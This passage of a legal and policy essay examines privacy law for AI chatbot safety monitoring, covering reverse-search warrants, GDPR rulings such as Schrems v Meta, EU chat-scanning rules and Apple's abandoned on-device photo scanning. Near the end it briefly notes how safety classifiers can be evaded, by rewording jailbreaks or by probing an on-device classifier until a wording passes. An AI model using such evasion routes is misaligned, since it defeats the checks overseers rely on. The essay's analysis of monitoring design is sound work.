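The Maine agents gave OpenAI a prompt and asked it to identify the user who had entered it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, calls this kind of demand a reverse search, and geofence warrants are the best-known type. Ohm argues that the Stored Communications Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches and that they are likely to violate the Fourth Amendment. He expects chatbots to be a target because they hold so much evidence.

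The closest precedents involve Google searches. In 2020 somebody set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of one family. The police had no suspects, so they got a warrant ordering Google to identify anyone who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. Google found 61 searches from eight accounts, which led the police to three teenagers.

One of them, Gavin Seymour, challenged the warrant. The Colorado Supreme Court held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that the state constitution protects the privacy of a person's search history, and that copying the history was a seizure. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch cited the seizure holding as support for treating data as property. The Colorado court also required courts to examine such warrants with "scrupulous exactitude", because searching is a way of exploring ideas. But it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had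 acted in good faith, and it did not decide whether a warrant that names no suspect can ever be valid.

Pennsylvania's highest court was less protective in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, decided in December 2025. It upheld a conviction in a case that began with a demand to identify everyone who had searched for a rape victim's name or address. According to the lead opinion, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. *Chatrie*, decided six months later, makes that position harder to maintain.

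The Maine warrant was about as narrow as a reverse search can be. Hardly anyone else can have asked ChatGPT about Sherlock Holmes and Q on or around the same April day, and the agents already had the replies to check against. The Perkins Coie panel thought that courts might accept precise demands like this more readily than a list of common search terms, and Kerr's argument for narrow geofence warrants supports the same view. But OpenAI still had to look through other people's chats to find the right one, and the same method could identify a thousand accounts. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI's policy requires a demand to identify the accounts "unambiguously", which should rule out a request for a list.

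A reverse search of chats can also go much further than matching words, because a language model can search for meaning. People rarely phrase a question the same way, so a search for an exact sentence would miss most of those who asked it. With a language model, an official could ask for everyone who wanted to know how to get abortion pills, or how to leave a husband without his finding out. Marta would be on the second list even though she never typed such a question. To draw up the list, a program would have to read every user's chats. The Fourth Amendment would apply because the official ordered the search, but it would not apply if the provider had searched for its own reasons.

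Providers that monitor chats for safety have already done part of the search that a court order or warrant might require. If asked for every account that a classifier had marked for self-harm, a provider could query the scores without searching the chats again. It could refuse on legal grounds, but it could not claim to be unable to comply, whereas Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History.

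## European law: Schrems v Meta and limits on combining personal data

Unlike the Fourth Amendment, European law applies when a provider compares a user's chats for its own reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers any "processing" of information about an identifiable person, and it counts combining data as processing. If Marta lived in Vienna, a company that read her five chats together would need a legal justification, even if it never told anyone what it found.

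### Facebook's file on Max Schrems

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta over how it used his data to choose advertisements. Facebook recorded what he did on its own site. It also tracked his visits to other websites through code that their owners had installed, such as the "like" button. The button sent data to Meta as soon as a page loaded, whether or not the visitor clicked it, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

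Some of the sites belonged to political parties, and others were for gay readers. Schrems then saw advertisements for an Austrian politician and others aimed at gay people, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data protection law. He had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, says in *CJEU: Meta must "minimise" use of personal data for ads* that Meta treated everything as one big "data pool", with data going back as far as 2004.

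On 4 October 2024 the CJEU ruled for Schrems on the main point. Under data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose, Meta may not combine and analyse everything it holds about people to choose their advertisements without any limit on the data's age or type. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) reports that the judges called unlimited storage for advertising a "disproportionate interference" with users' rights. The court set no maximum period and left the Austrian courts to decide how long Meta could justify keeping the data.

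Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion in Vienna in 2019 to criticise Facebook. The judges thought he might have made that fact public, but they held that this did not allow Meta to collect and analyse other data about his sexual orientation from elsewhere. The American third-party doctrine is much harsher, since it can end a customer's protection for everything she has given to a company.

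The ruling concerns advertising, so it does not directly forbid a 30-day safety log. Anthropic's log also has a time limit, unlike Meta's pooled data. The log is harder to defend on the type of data it keeps, because it includes questions about custody as well as requests for malware. Anthropic could answer that nobody knows beforehand which requests will form a pattern. That is a good reason to store everything for a while, but not to run every possible analysis on it. Detecting hackers, for example, does not require inferring which users are leaving their spouses.

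### Combining data across services

An earlier case began in 2019, when Germany's competition regulator, the Bundeskartellamt, barred Meta from combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites without their consent (*CJEU decision in Facebook proceeding*). Meta appealed, and a German court asked the CJEU what the GDPR allows.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) rejected most of Meta's justifications. It found that Meta's contract with users did not require it to combine their data, because people can use Facebook without its sister services. The judges also wrote that tracking on this scale could make users feel that their private lives were being continuously monitored. Meta could still rely on consent, but users had to be free to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up Facebook, if necessary by paying a reasonable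 fee.

Meta also argued that it needed the data for security. The CJEU accepted security as a legitimate aim, but told the German court to check whether protecting Facebook required data from outside Facebook. A provider that compares Marta's chats with each other therefore has a stronger case than one that also uses her email and search history. This matters more to Google, which runs all three services, than to a company that runs only a chatbot.

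### A legal ground for monitoring

The GDPR allows companies to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Consent does not suit misuse checks, because fraudsters would refuse it. The contract ground is also a poor fit, because it covers only processing needed to provide the service, and a chatbot can answer a question about custody without looking up an earlier one about buses. Most safety monitoring would have to rely on "legitimate interests". The company must have a legitimate interest and tell users what it is, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and users' interests must not outweigh it.

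Safety monitoring easily meets the legitimate interest requirement. The GDPR's preamble names network security and fraud prevention as examples. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave fraud detection as an example in its opinion on AI models. The company can also rely on other people's interests, such as those of the pensioners whose bank passwords whoever ran the twelve accounts was trying to get.

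Necessity is harder to prove. The company must show that no less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively. Anthropic made this harder for itself in September by exempting some customers from its 30-day rule. A regulator could ask why checks on incoming requests are enough for a bank but not for a small design firm. If Anthropic answered that a known bank poses less risk, it would need evidence, because the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company. OpenAI would have to show that its safety summaries work better than looking only at the current chat, and a regulator could demand the starting rates that OpenAI left out of its published tests.

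The balancing test then depends on the scale of the monitoring, its effect on people and what users reasonably expect. European law requires a provider to be open about its monitoring, and one that clearly tells users about its checks is more likely to pass the test. In the United States after *Warshak*, by contrast, a company that announces that it monitors messages may weaken its customers' protection against the police.

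When a bank sends its clients' details to Claude, the bank normally decides how to use them and Anthropic acts on its instructions. If Anthropic keeps the same text for its own misuse checks, it makes that decision itself and probably needs its own legal ground. This helps explain why the banks thought they would have to notify their customers and rewrite contracts.

### Monitoring on behalf of the police

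In the Meta case, the CJEU set a limit that American law lacks. It held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent and detect crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. The company may share such information if a law requires it.

The distinction is fairly easy to apply when a search has a single purpose. OpenAI can look for banned users to keep them off its product, but it could not justify searching everyone's chats to supply the police with suspects. In practice one search can serve both purposes, so a regulator would have to look at what the company does with the results.

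The GDPR also allows companies to process personal data to protect someone's "vital interests", which covers threats to life. But the judges held that a commercial network cannot use this ground to monitor everybody in a "purely abstract and preventive manner". A provider that has already found a detailed plan to kill a particular person could probably rely on it to warn the police, but could not use it to read every user's chats in search of such plans.

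European companies may also have less choice about reporting threats than American ones. The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, requires companies that host users' content to alert the authorities if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It remains unsettled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content.

### Using the data for something else

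Purpose limitation also bars a provider from reusing chats for a purpose incompatible with the one they were collected for. The GDPR lists factors for judging compatibility: how closely the purposes are linked, the circumstances in which the person gave the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the person, and what safeguards protect the data.

A safety summary that leads ChatGPT to answer more gently easily passes this test, because Marta wrote to ChatGPT to get a helpful answer and the summary serves that purpose. Sending the summary to an insurer would fail. Giving it to staff who decide whether to call the police falls between these two cases, and the possible consequences for Marta count heavily against it.

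Companies can avoid the test by listing many purposes from the start. But the GDPR requires purposes to be specified and explicit, and "keeping people safe" is probably too vague to cover both giving someone a helpline number and sending police to them.

Anthropic promised not to use its 30-day logs for training. In the United States, that promise is the main protection, and the company has already loosened other parts of its wording. In Europe, if Anthropic reversed that decision, the GDPR's compatibility test would still apply to the chats it had already stored. Breaches of the GDPR's basic principles can bring fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

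### How long is necessary

Storage limitation, another GDPR principle, requires a company to delete or anonymize personal data it no longer needs. The regulation does not set a number of days. Thirty days may be lawful, but Anthropic would have to explain that number to a regulator, and it has not explained it publicly. Evidence that most coordinated misuse comes to light in the first week would make the other three weeks hard to defend.

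The seven-year period for which Anthropic may keep classifier scores is harder to defend. The GDPR also requires accurate data, and nobody can check a score once the company has deleted the text it was based on. Anthropic might argue that it needs old scores to recognise repeat offenders. That could justify keeping a record of banned accounts, but it is a weak reason to keep scores on people a reviewer cleared.

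European users can also ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. In 2017 the CJEU held, in a case about an Irish accountancy exam, that an examiner's comments on a script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a safety summary about Marta is her personal data even though a program wrote it. European users therefore have a legal way to find out whether OpenAI writes summaries about them, subject to exceptions, but those who never suspect that a summary exists are unlikely to ask.

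### When harmless chats become health data

The GDPR prohibits processing information that reveals a person's health, sex life, religion or political opinions, among other things, unless an exception applies. The CJEU has interpreted this broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the prohibition covered a fact that readers had to infer. In the Meta case, it added that the prohibition applies even if the information is wrong or the company was not trying to find it.

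The limit on combining personal data in Schrems v Meta is the closest European equivalent of the mosaic theory, and it applies to companies. A safety summary that mistook Marta's plans for signs of suicide would be health data about her despite being wrong.

The exceptions are narrow. One is explicit consent, which Marta could give. The exception for vital interests applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which is not true of most people who feel suicidal. The exception for substantial public interest must be based on a specific law. Without such a law, OpenAI would probably have to ask European users for explicit consent before keeping notes about suicide risk. Some people who need help would refuse, though Trusted Contact shows that a safety feature can work on an opt-in basis.

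The law, rather perversely, makes it easier to justify a log that protects strangers from fraud than a short note meant to help the person it describes. There is a reason to restrict such notes, since a leaked note about suicide could lead to someone losing their job. But a lawmaker who wanted chatbots to respond well to people in despair would write a clearer exception.

The CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. Nearly any month of chats contains something about somebody's health, so the ruling, taken literally, would make it unlawful to store most chat histories without explicit consent. The judges were considering how Meta tracked people across the web, and probably did not intend to prohibit a service that people use to ask about their health. However, a provider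 cannot be sure that a court would exempt it.

### Decisions by a program alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with limited exceptions, not to be subject to a decision made by a program alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Giving a user a gentler reply falls well short of that. Closing the account of a translator who needs it for work might qualify, and automatically reporting a user to the police almost certainly would.

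Companies usually say that staff make the final decision, but it may still count as automated. In December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit score calculated by the German company Schufa was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. If a provider's reviewers approve nearly every flag, a user could similarly argue that the classifier made the decision. The provider's best evidence against this would be how often its reviewers overrule the classifier.

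### Germany's two judgments on combining data

The GDPR sets most of the limits on how companies combine personal data, while German constitutional law separately limits the state. In 1983, the year the US Supreme Court allowed police to track a car with a beeper in *Knotts*, West Germany planned a census of its whole population and intended to let local authorities use the answers to correct their own registers. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed the census but struck down the rule on registers. It held that people have a right to "informational self-determination", meaning a say over how others use data about them. The judges reasoned that no piece of personal data is trivial any more, because computers can link and reuse any fact. An American court first accepted similar reasoning about police tracking 27 years later, in *Maynard*.

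The court applied the idea to modern police software in 2023. Laws in Hesse and Hamburg let officers link separate police databases and analyse them together to prevent serious crime. Police in Hesse were already doing this thousands of times a year with hessenDATA, a system built on software from the American company Palantir. Police in Hamburg had not yet used the power.

In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court describes two separate intrusions on a person's rights. The police intrude when they collect the data, and again when they analyse it automatically, because the analysis can produce new knowledge and come close to a full profile. The second intrusion needs its own justification, even if the police obtained every record lawfully.

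This avoids most of Kerr's questions about the mosaic theory. A German judge does not have to decide when a series of small acts became a search, because the law regulates the analysis itself. It is still difficult to decide how serious each analysis is. The court said this depends on the type and amount of data, how much the analysis can reveal, how often it goes wrong and how hard it is to trace how the software reached its results. For the most intrusive methods, the police need signs of an identifiable danger to something as important as a person's life. If the software only finds what officers could realistically have found by hand, more slowly, the police may only need to respect the purposes for which they collected the data.

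Neither law met the standard, because both let the police enter data about victims, witnesses and bystanders as well as suspects, and neither limited the methods. The states argued that the more powerful tools did not exist yet, but the judges ruled on what the laws allowed. According to bidt, a Bavarian research institute, the judges assumed that the police might use artificial intelligence. Judge Hill took a similar view of license plate readers in Oklahoma, while Judge Lewis in Alabama refused to consider what the technology might become. The German judges had the easier task because they could read the limits of the power in a statute instead of guessing how a camera network would grow.

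The judgment binds the police and lawmakers, so it does not apply to Anthropic's own comparisons. It would apply if German police obtained a provider's archive and ran it through a system like hessenDATA. A model that searched a month of chats for warning signs would find things no officer could find by hand, so the police would first need evidence of an identifiable danger.

### Laws that make companies store data

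European governments have repeatedly ordered phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications in case the police need them later. In 2014 the CJEU struck down the EU's law on this, the Data Retention Directive. Several countries kept similar laws, and disputes over them continued.

Germany's version was modest by comparison. It required companies to keep traffic data, such as who called whom and when, for ten weeks and location data for four weeks, but not the content of messages. The companies SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland challenged it, and in September 2022 the CJEU held that EU law did not allow it. The judges thought that even a short period of such records could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. Governments may order this kind of general storage only for a limited time, when they face a serious threat to national security. To fight serious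 crime, they may order companies to keep records about particular groups or places, or to preserve existing records for an investigation.

Anthropic's log covers almost exactly four weeks. If a European government required every AI provider to keep all chats for 30 days to help the police, the law would probably fail in court, since chats reveal far more than call records. The rulings rest partly on rules for telecoms companies, so a government could argue that the rulings do not cover chatbots, but the judges' reasoning about private life would apply to them just as well.

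In 2024 the CJEU was more permissive in *La Quadrature du Net*. A French agency was identifying people who shared copyrighted files by asking internet companies who had used particular IP addresses. The court let the agency do this without a judge's approval, provided that the companies kept those records strictly separate from their other customer data.

The agency's procedure had three stages, the last of which could lead to prosecution. By then, the agency would be linking the same person to several film or music titles, which might reveal something intimate. The judges therefore required a court or an independent body to approve the link at that stage, and did not allow a fully automated check. Few rules on combining personal data have such a definite trigger. The third-stage trigger came from the French procedure, so it would not transfer directly to chats, but it shows that a legal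 system can set a point for review while accepting that earlier stages also affect privacy.

Under these rulings and the Meta case, a company usually cannot store everyone's data for the police on its own initiative, and a government usually cannot order it to. A company that stores chats for its own good reasons can still receive a lawful demand for them. The next test of these limits may come from European proposals on scanning private messages for child abuse material.

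### What regulators have done to AI companies

In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the service ten days later. In November 2024 it imposed the best-known European penalty against an AI provider, a €15 million fine on OpenAI that has since been overturned. The Garante had found that OpenAI failed to report the breach properly, trained on personal data without an adequate legal basis, explained too little to users and failed to check their ages.

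A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision, so the Garante no longer had the power to impose the fine. The Irish Data Protection Commission is now responsible for the questions about OpenAI's conduct.

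That commission supervises a large share of the world's biggest technology companies, and critics accuse it of moving slowly. The campaign group noyb says the commission had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed, though companies were still fighting many of them in court. The annulled fine was the only final European decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

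The same article credits regulators for what they achieved without fines. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and introduced age checks. Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts for almost a year after pressure from the Irish commission, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train Grok. These were large concessions, but they set no precedent, so other companies cannot tell what the law requires of them.

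In July 2026 Italy's Garante imposed a smaller fine, €158,000, on the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* lists gaps in its privacy notice, a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors. The company was also late in appointing an EU representative, which suggests it had no European base and so no lead regulator in another EU country.

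None of these cases concerned comparing a user's chats for safety. The Italian findings about age checks and minors even support more oversight of users, since they were that companies had done too little to protect some of them. A provider may have to learn more about its users to comply with one part of the law while keeping less data about them to comply with another.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

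In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported in March that a first compromise among the member states had removed several of the most dangerous changes. EDRi still wanted the EU to reject the whole package.

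On 21 October the member states agreed on their negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). For monitoring, the definition matters more than the AI training provisions that made headlines, because under the Commission's version a company might have argued that a risk score attached to a code it could not itself trace to a person was outside the GDPR.

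The part on training could also affect monitoring, because providers train their classifiers on real conversations. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the Commission's text confirms legitimate interests as a legal basis for training but keeps the duties to be open with users and limit the data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German site netzpolitik.org, Rudl objects that the member states' position often makes data easier to use at the expense of privacy.

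The Commission had also proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. That might help a provider whose logs happen to contain health details. It would not obviously help with a note the program makes about suicide, because the program records that health information on purpose. The member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final text, and the current rules apply until they do.

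## On-device analysis: Apple's photo scanning plan and Google's location history

European law limits what a company may do with the data it holds. A company can also avoid holding the data by leaving it on users' phones or running its checks there, which is known as on-device analysis. Google moved its users' location records to their phones in 2025. Apple planned in 2021 to have iPhones check their owners' photos, but dropped the plan after security researchers criticized it. An AI provider could borrow from either design to look for misuse without building an archive, though neither fits chats well.

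### Google gives up its archive

Until July 2025 Google kept everyone's Location History in one central store. It then moved the records onto users' phones, and says that as a result it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. The Supreme Court observed in *Chatrie* that central storage had made no real difference to users, who could open the record on their phones as if it were stored there.

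There may be about as much location data as before, but nobody can search all of it at once. To find out who had been near the credit union in Midlothian, an officer would have to examine every phone that had been there, without knowing whose phones those were. He could still get a warrant for the phone of someone he already suspected. Baltimore had tried to limit its archive by promising to delete pictures after 45 days. Google's change does more, because users can keep records of their own movements for years without adding to a database that covers everybody.

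Marta gains less than most people. If her husband knows the code to her phone, he can read her location record there, as he could before July 2025.

Google could make this change without losing much because a record of someone's own journeys works just as well when it is stored on their phone. An AI provider that kept chat logs only on users' phones would be unable to link the twelve accounts that were after pensioners' bank passwords, since the requests could be spread across several devices.

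### How Apple's scan would have worked

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Other companies ran such checks on their own servers, where a program can read every photo. Apple (2021) wanted to find collections of illegal pictures while learning nothing about a user's other photos.

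Child safety organisations would supply hashes of known images, because Apple could not legally hold the images. Apple would use only hashes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted. It would encrypt the list so that phone owners could not read it, and include it in the operating system of every iPhone.

Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute its hash with a program called NeuralHash, which gives the same hash even if someone has resized or cropped the picture. The phone would then compare the hash with the encrypted list, using a method that hid the result even from the phone itself. It would put the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy of the photo into a "safety voucher" and upload that with the picture.

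The method is a version of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest. Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) explains that Apple's variant reveals the common items only if there are enough of them. Apple set the threshold at about 30.

Mathematics can enforce such a threshold. Suppose the key that opens the vouchers is the height at which a straight line crosses the left edge of a graph. One point on the line leaves every height possible, but two points determine it. A more complicated curve can require 30 points. Each matching voucher would give Apple one point, so 29 matches would reveal nothing about the key, and a thirtieth would let Apple open all the matching vouchers. Phones would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches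 of someone below the threshold.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers could open its matching vouchers but no others. A second hash program, which Apple would keep secret, would check the low-resolution copies, and then an employee would look at them. If they showed child abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

### Thirty matches

The threshold was meant to protect people with innocent photos. Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much higher false-match rate, one in a million, and aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any one account below one in a trillion.

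At a false match rate of one in a million per photo, someone with 10,000 photos would expect 0.01 false matches, which means about a 1% chance of at least one. If a single match were enough to flag an account, about a million innocent people among 100 million such users would come under suspicion. The chance of 30 false matches is roughly 0.01 to the 30th power divided by 30 factorial, which is a decimal point followed by 92 zeros before any other digit. A threshold of five would have met Apple's target for this user. Apple chose 30 to allow for a library bigger than any it stored.

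This arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that one false match doesn't make another more likely. That is mostly true of photos, but a parent might take forty nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake in one minute, and if NeuralHash falsely matches one, it may well falsely match the rest. An attacker could also send someone 30 harmless pictures, each altered to match an entry on the list. The second hash and the human reviewer would probably have caught both cases.

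### Why the threshold does not work for chats

When a classifier misreads several of one person's chats, the errors usually have the same cause. A novelist writing about a drug lab may ask about chemicals, police raids and prison sentences for months, and if the classifier misreads one of those chats, it will probably misread most of them.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one chat in a thousand, and every user has 1,000 chats. If the errors fell at random, each user would expect one false flag and nobody would reach 30. But the average would be the same if one user in 500 were writing a thriller and the classifier flagged half of that user's chats, giving each writer about 500 false flags. A threshold of 30 flags would catch every writer, and the other users would not need it because they would have no flags. On a service with 100 million users, that would be 200,000 writers, and raising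 the threshold to 100 would not spare any of them.

Marta's chats have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A program that treated her questions about the tablets and the lease as two separate warnings of suicide would count one misunderstanding twice.

The hidden list would not work for most chats either, because their text is new. It could catch text that people copy word for word, such as a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards) shared on a forum, but anyone who reworded the prompt would probably avoid detection.

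### The case against scanning on phones

The best-known criticism of Apple's plan is *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, October 2021). Its fourteen authors include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent modern cryptography. *Bugs in our Pockets* calls the technique client-side scanning and argues that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices.

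Critics argue that a government could widen the list. The program could match hashes of any images, including photos of a banned religious leader or a protest. Device owners could not tell, because the list is encrypted and nobody may publish the original images. Apple had given way to governments before, moving its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control and removing a Russian opposition voting app from its store. Requiring two governments to submit the same hashes would not help much if, say, Russia and Belarus worked together. Apple could also come under pressure to lower the threshold of 30 matches.

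Their other main objection is that scanning moves into private space. A server can check only what the user has uploaded, while a program on a phone could reach everything stored there, including notes the owner never meant to send anyone. Apple limited its scan to photos being uploaded to iCloud, but that was a policy choice that a small software change could reverse.

The worry about the hash list applies nearly as well to servers, since Google's customers cannot inspect its hashes either. The argument about private space is stronger because it applies only to phones. Someone who distrusts Google's scan can keep her photos off Google's servers, but if a law made every phone scan every file, she would have nowhere else to put them. Apple's design, however, let users avoid the scan by switching off iCloud Photos.

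The critics also doubted that the scan would catch many determined offenders. Programmers took barely two weeks to reverse-engineer a version of NeuralHash that was already on iPhones. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made harmless-looking images whose hashes matched those of different pictures. Abelson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of test images escape detection by similar hashing programs.

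### Apple's defence and withdrawal

Apple had anticipated much of this in August. It shipped the same operating system to users everywhere, so it could not give one person or country a different list. It promised to publish a fingerprint of the list that users could compare with the one on their own phones, and to let outside auditors check how it had built the list. If someone added a picture of a protest, Apple's reviewers would see that the matches were not child abuse and report nobody. Apple also said it would refuse any request to add other material.

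These safeguards work well against secret tampering. A corrupt official or a hacker inside one child safety organisation would achieve very little. They are weaker against a government that acts openly, because it could legally require Apple to extend the list and instruct its reviewers accordingly. Apple's promise to refuse would then depend on its willingness to stop selling phones in that country.

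Apple postponed the plan about a month after announcing it. Abelson and colleagues praised the company for the delay and for publishing enough detail to let outsiders test the design. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to a post that dates the plan's abandonment to December 2022. When Apple explained its decision in August 2023, it gave reasons similar to its critics', including the danger that scanning for one kind of material would lead to demands to scan for others.

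### A warning that stays on the phone

Alongside the photo scan, Apple had announced a feature that parents could turn on for a child's account. A classifier on the phone would look for sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app. If it found one, the phone would ask the child twice whether to continue. For a child under 13, the parent could also choose to be notified if the child continued. Apple would receive no information in either case.

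This classifier's task is harder than NeuralHash's because it has to classify new pictures, and it presumably makes more mistakes. But a mistake usually means a child sees one unnecessary warning, so the feature can tolerate an error rate that would be unacceptable in a system that reported people to the police.

The notice to parents was the weak point. Abelson and colleagues warned that such alerts could out gay children to their parents. Apple had also considered the case of an abuser who forces a partner to use a child's account. It pointed out that the partner would see a warning before the phone sent any notice, and could still decline.

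| | Google's Location History since July 2025 | Apple's photo plan (abandoned) | Apple's warnings in Messages, as announced in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens on the phone | The phone stores the record | The phone compares photos with a hidden list | A classifier judges pictures |
| What the company can read | Nothing, by Google's account | Matching photos, after about 30 matches | Nothing |
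| Who might hear about it | Anyone who can unlock or search the phone | NCMEC, and through it the police | The child, and sometimes a parent |

### Europe's rules on scanning messages

The argument about scanning on phones has continued in the EU, where it concerns private messages. EU privacy law restricts what companies may do with the messages they carry, but a temporary exception from 2021 let them search voluntarily for child sexual abuse material. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exception (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it lapsed on 3 April.

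The Council of the EU's *Statement of the Council’s reasons* (2026) explains that the member states could not extend the law because it had already expired, so they put most of its text into a new regulation. It took effect over the summer and runs until 3 April 2028. The regulation exempts end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

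Negotiators are still working on a permanent law, which critics call "chat control". The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have covered encrypted messages. Member states dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025, and by mid-2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), on a community news site, summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November on the remaining disputes. At least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online for sexual abuse). Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require approval in advance.

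A later leak raised the question of encryption again. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on phones before a message is encrypted. The wording was still a draft, and nobody had agreed to it.

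Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed a letter against the plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account. The Internet Watch Foundation, which collects reports of child abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the talks finished without delay (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December but had not settled the main points by 2 December. If they fail to agree, the temporary rules continue until 2028.

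These rules cover services that carry messages between people, so they probably don't apply to a conversation with a chatbot. But the dispute over known images and grooming matters for AI too, because a hash can find a known image, while finding grooming requires a program to judge what a conversation means, as any safety check on chats does. If lawmakers applied Parliament's insistence on named suspects to chatbots, it would rule out cross-conversation monitoring, which is meant to find people nobody suspects yet.

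### Checking AI chats on the phone

Some small AI models run entirely on a phone, and their makers don't need to receive anything. Most chatbots run on the provider's computers, which must receive the text before the model can answer, so scanning the text on the phone first would hide nothing from the provider.

The phone could still take over comparing chats. The provider would answer each request and then discard it, as it does under zero data retention, while the phone kept the history. A small classifier on the phone would read the earlier chats and, if it found something serious, send the provider a short safety signal, such as a category and a severity, instead of the text. Marta's questions about the bus, the tablets and the lease would then never be stored together on a company's server.

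A classifier on a user's device would have less computing power than one run by the provider. Abelson and colleagues cited Europol, the EU's police agency, which in 2021 scanned texts for about 5,000 words related to drugs and guns. They expected that scanning everyone's phone for the same words would lead to reports on hunters, gun collectors and writers. Phones can now run small language models, which should do better than a word list. But working out what somebody intends from months of text is difficult even for a large model, and the errors would be concentrated among the same groups.

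Tampering is a more serious problem. The owner of a phone can study the classifier on it, try wordings until one passes, or delete the history. A provider that runs its classifier on a server can notice somebody probing it and stop answering. A skilled attacker may also extract some of the classifier's training examples, which would be dangerous if they included recipes for weapons. And a fraudster can buy another phone or use the API, which doesn't require a phone.

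A phone also can't compare its owner with anyone else, so it would miss the pension fraud. Spam filters work well partly because they learn from reports by millions of people and can group similar messages from many accounts.

On-device checks therefore suit cases where the user has no reason to defeat them. Someone in despair is unlikely to alter their phone's software to avoid seeing a helpline number. OpenAI's safety summaries, which make ChatGPT answer more carefully, could in principle be kept on the phone. Anthropic's 30-day log could not, because it is meant to catch hackers and fraudsters, who would alter or bypass the software. If the phone could also alert the police, even people in despair would have a reason to switch the check off.

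### A phone that reports its owner

Phones already scan a great deal of what their owners do. Abelson and colleagues point out that antivirus software and ad blockers do this to protect the user, while client-side scanning works against the user. The warnings in Messages mostly protect the user, as antivirus software does. Apple's photo plan would have used people's own phones to check them on behalf of others, even though almost nobody would have been reported.

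The privacy of a check depends on whether anything leaves the phone without the owner's consent and who receives it, not merely on whether the check runs on the phone. Apple's plan would still have intruded less than a server that can read every photo. Judge Posner's argument that sifting by a machine cannot invade privacy applies unusually well to the plan, because no person could have read the results until an account reached the threshold number of matches. The objection is that an update could change what the software does.

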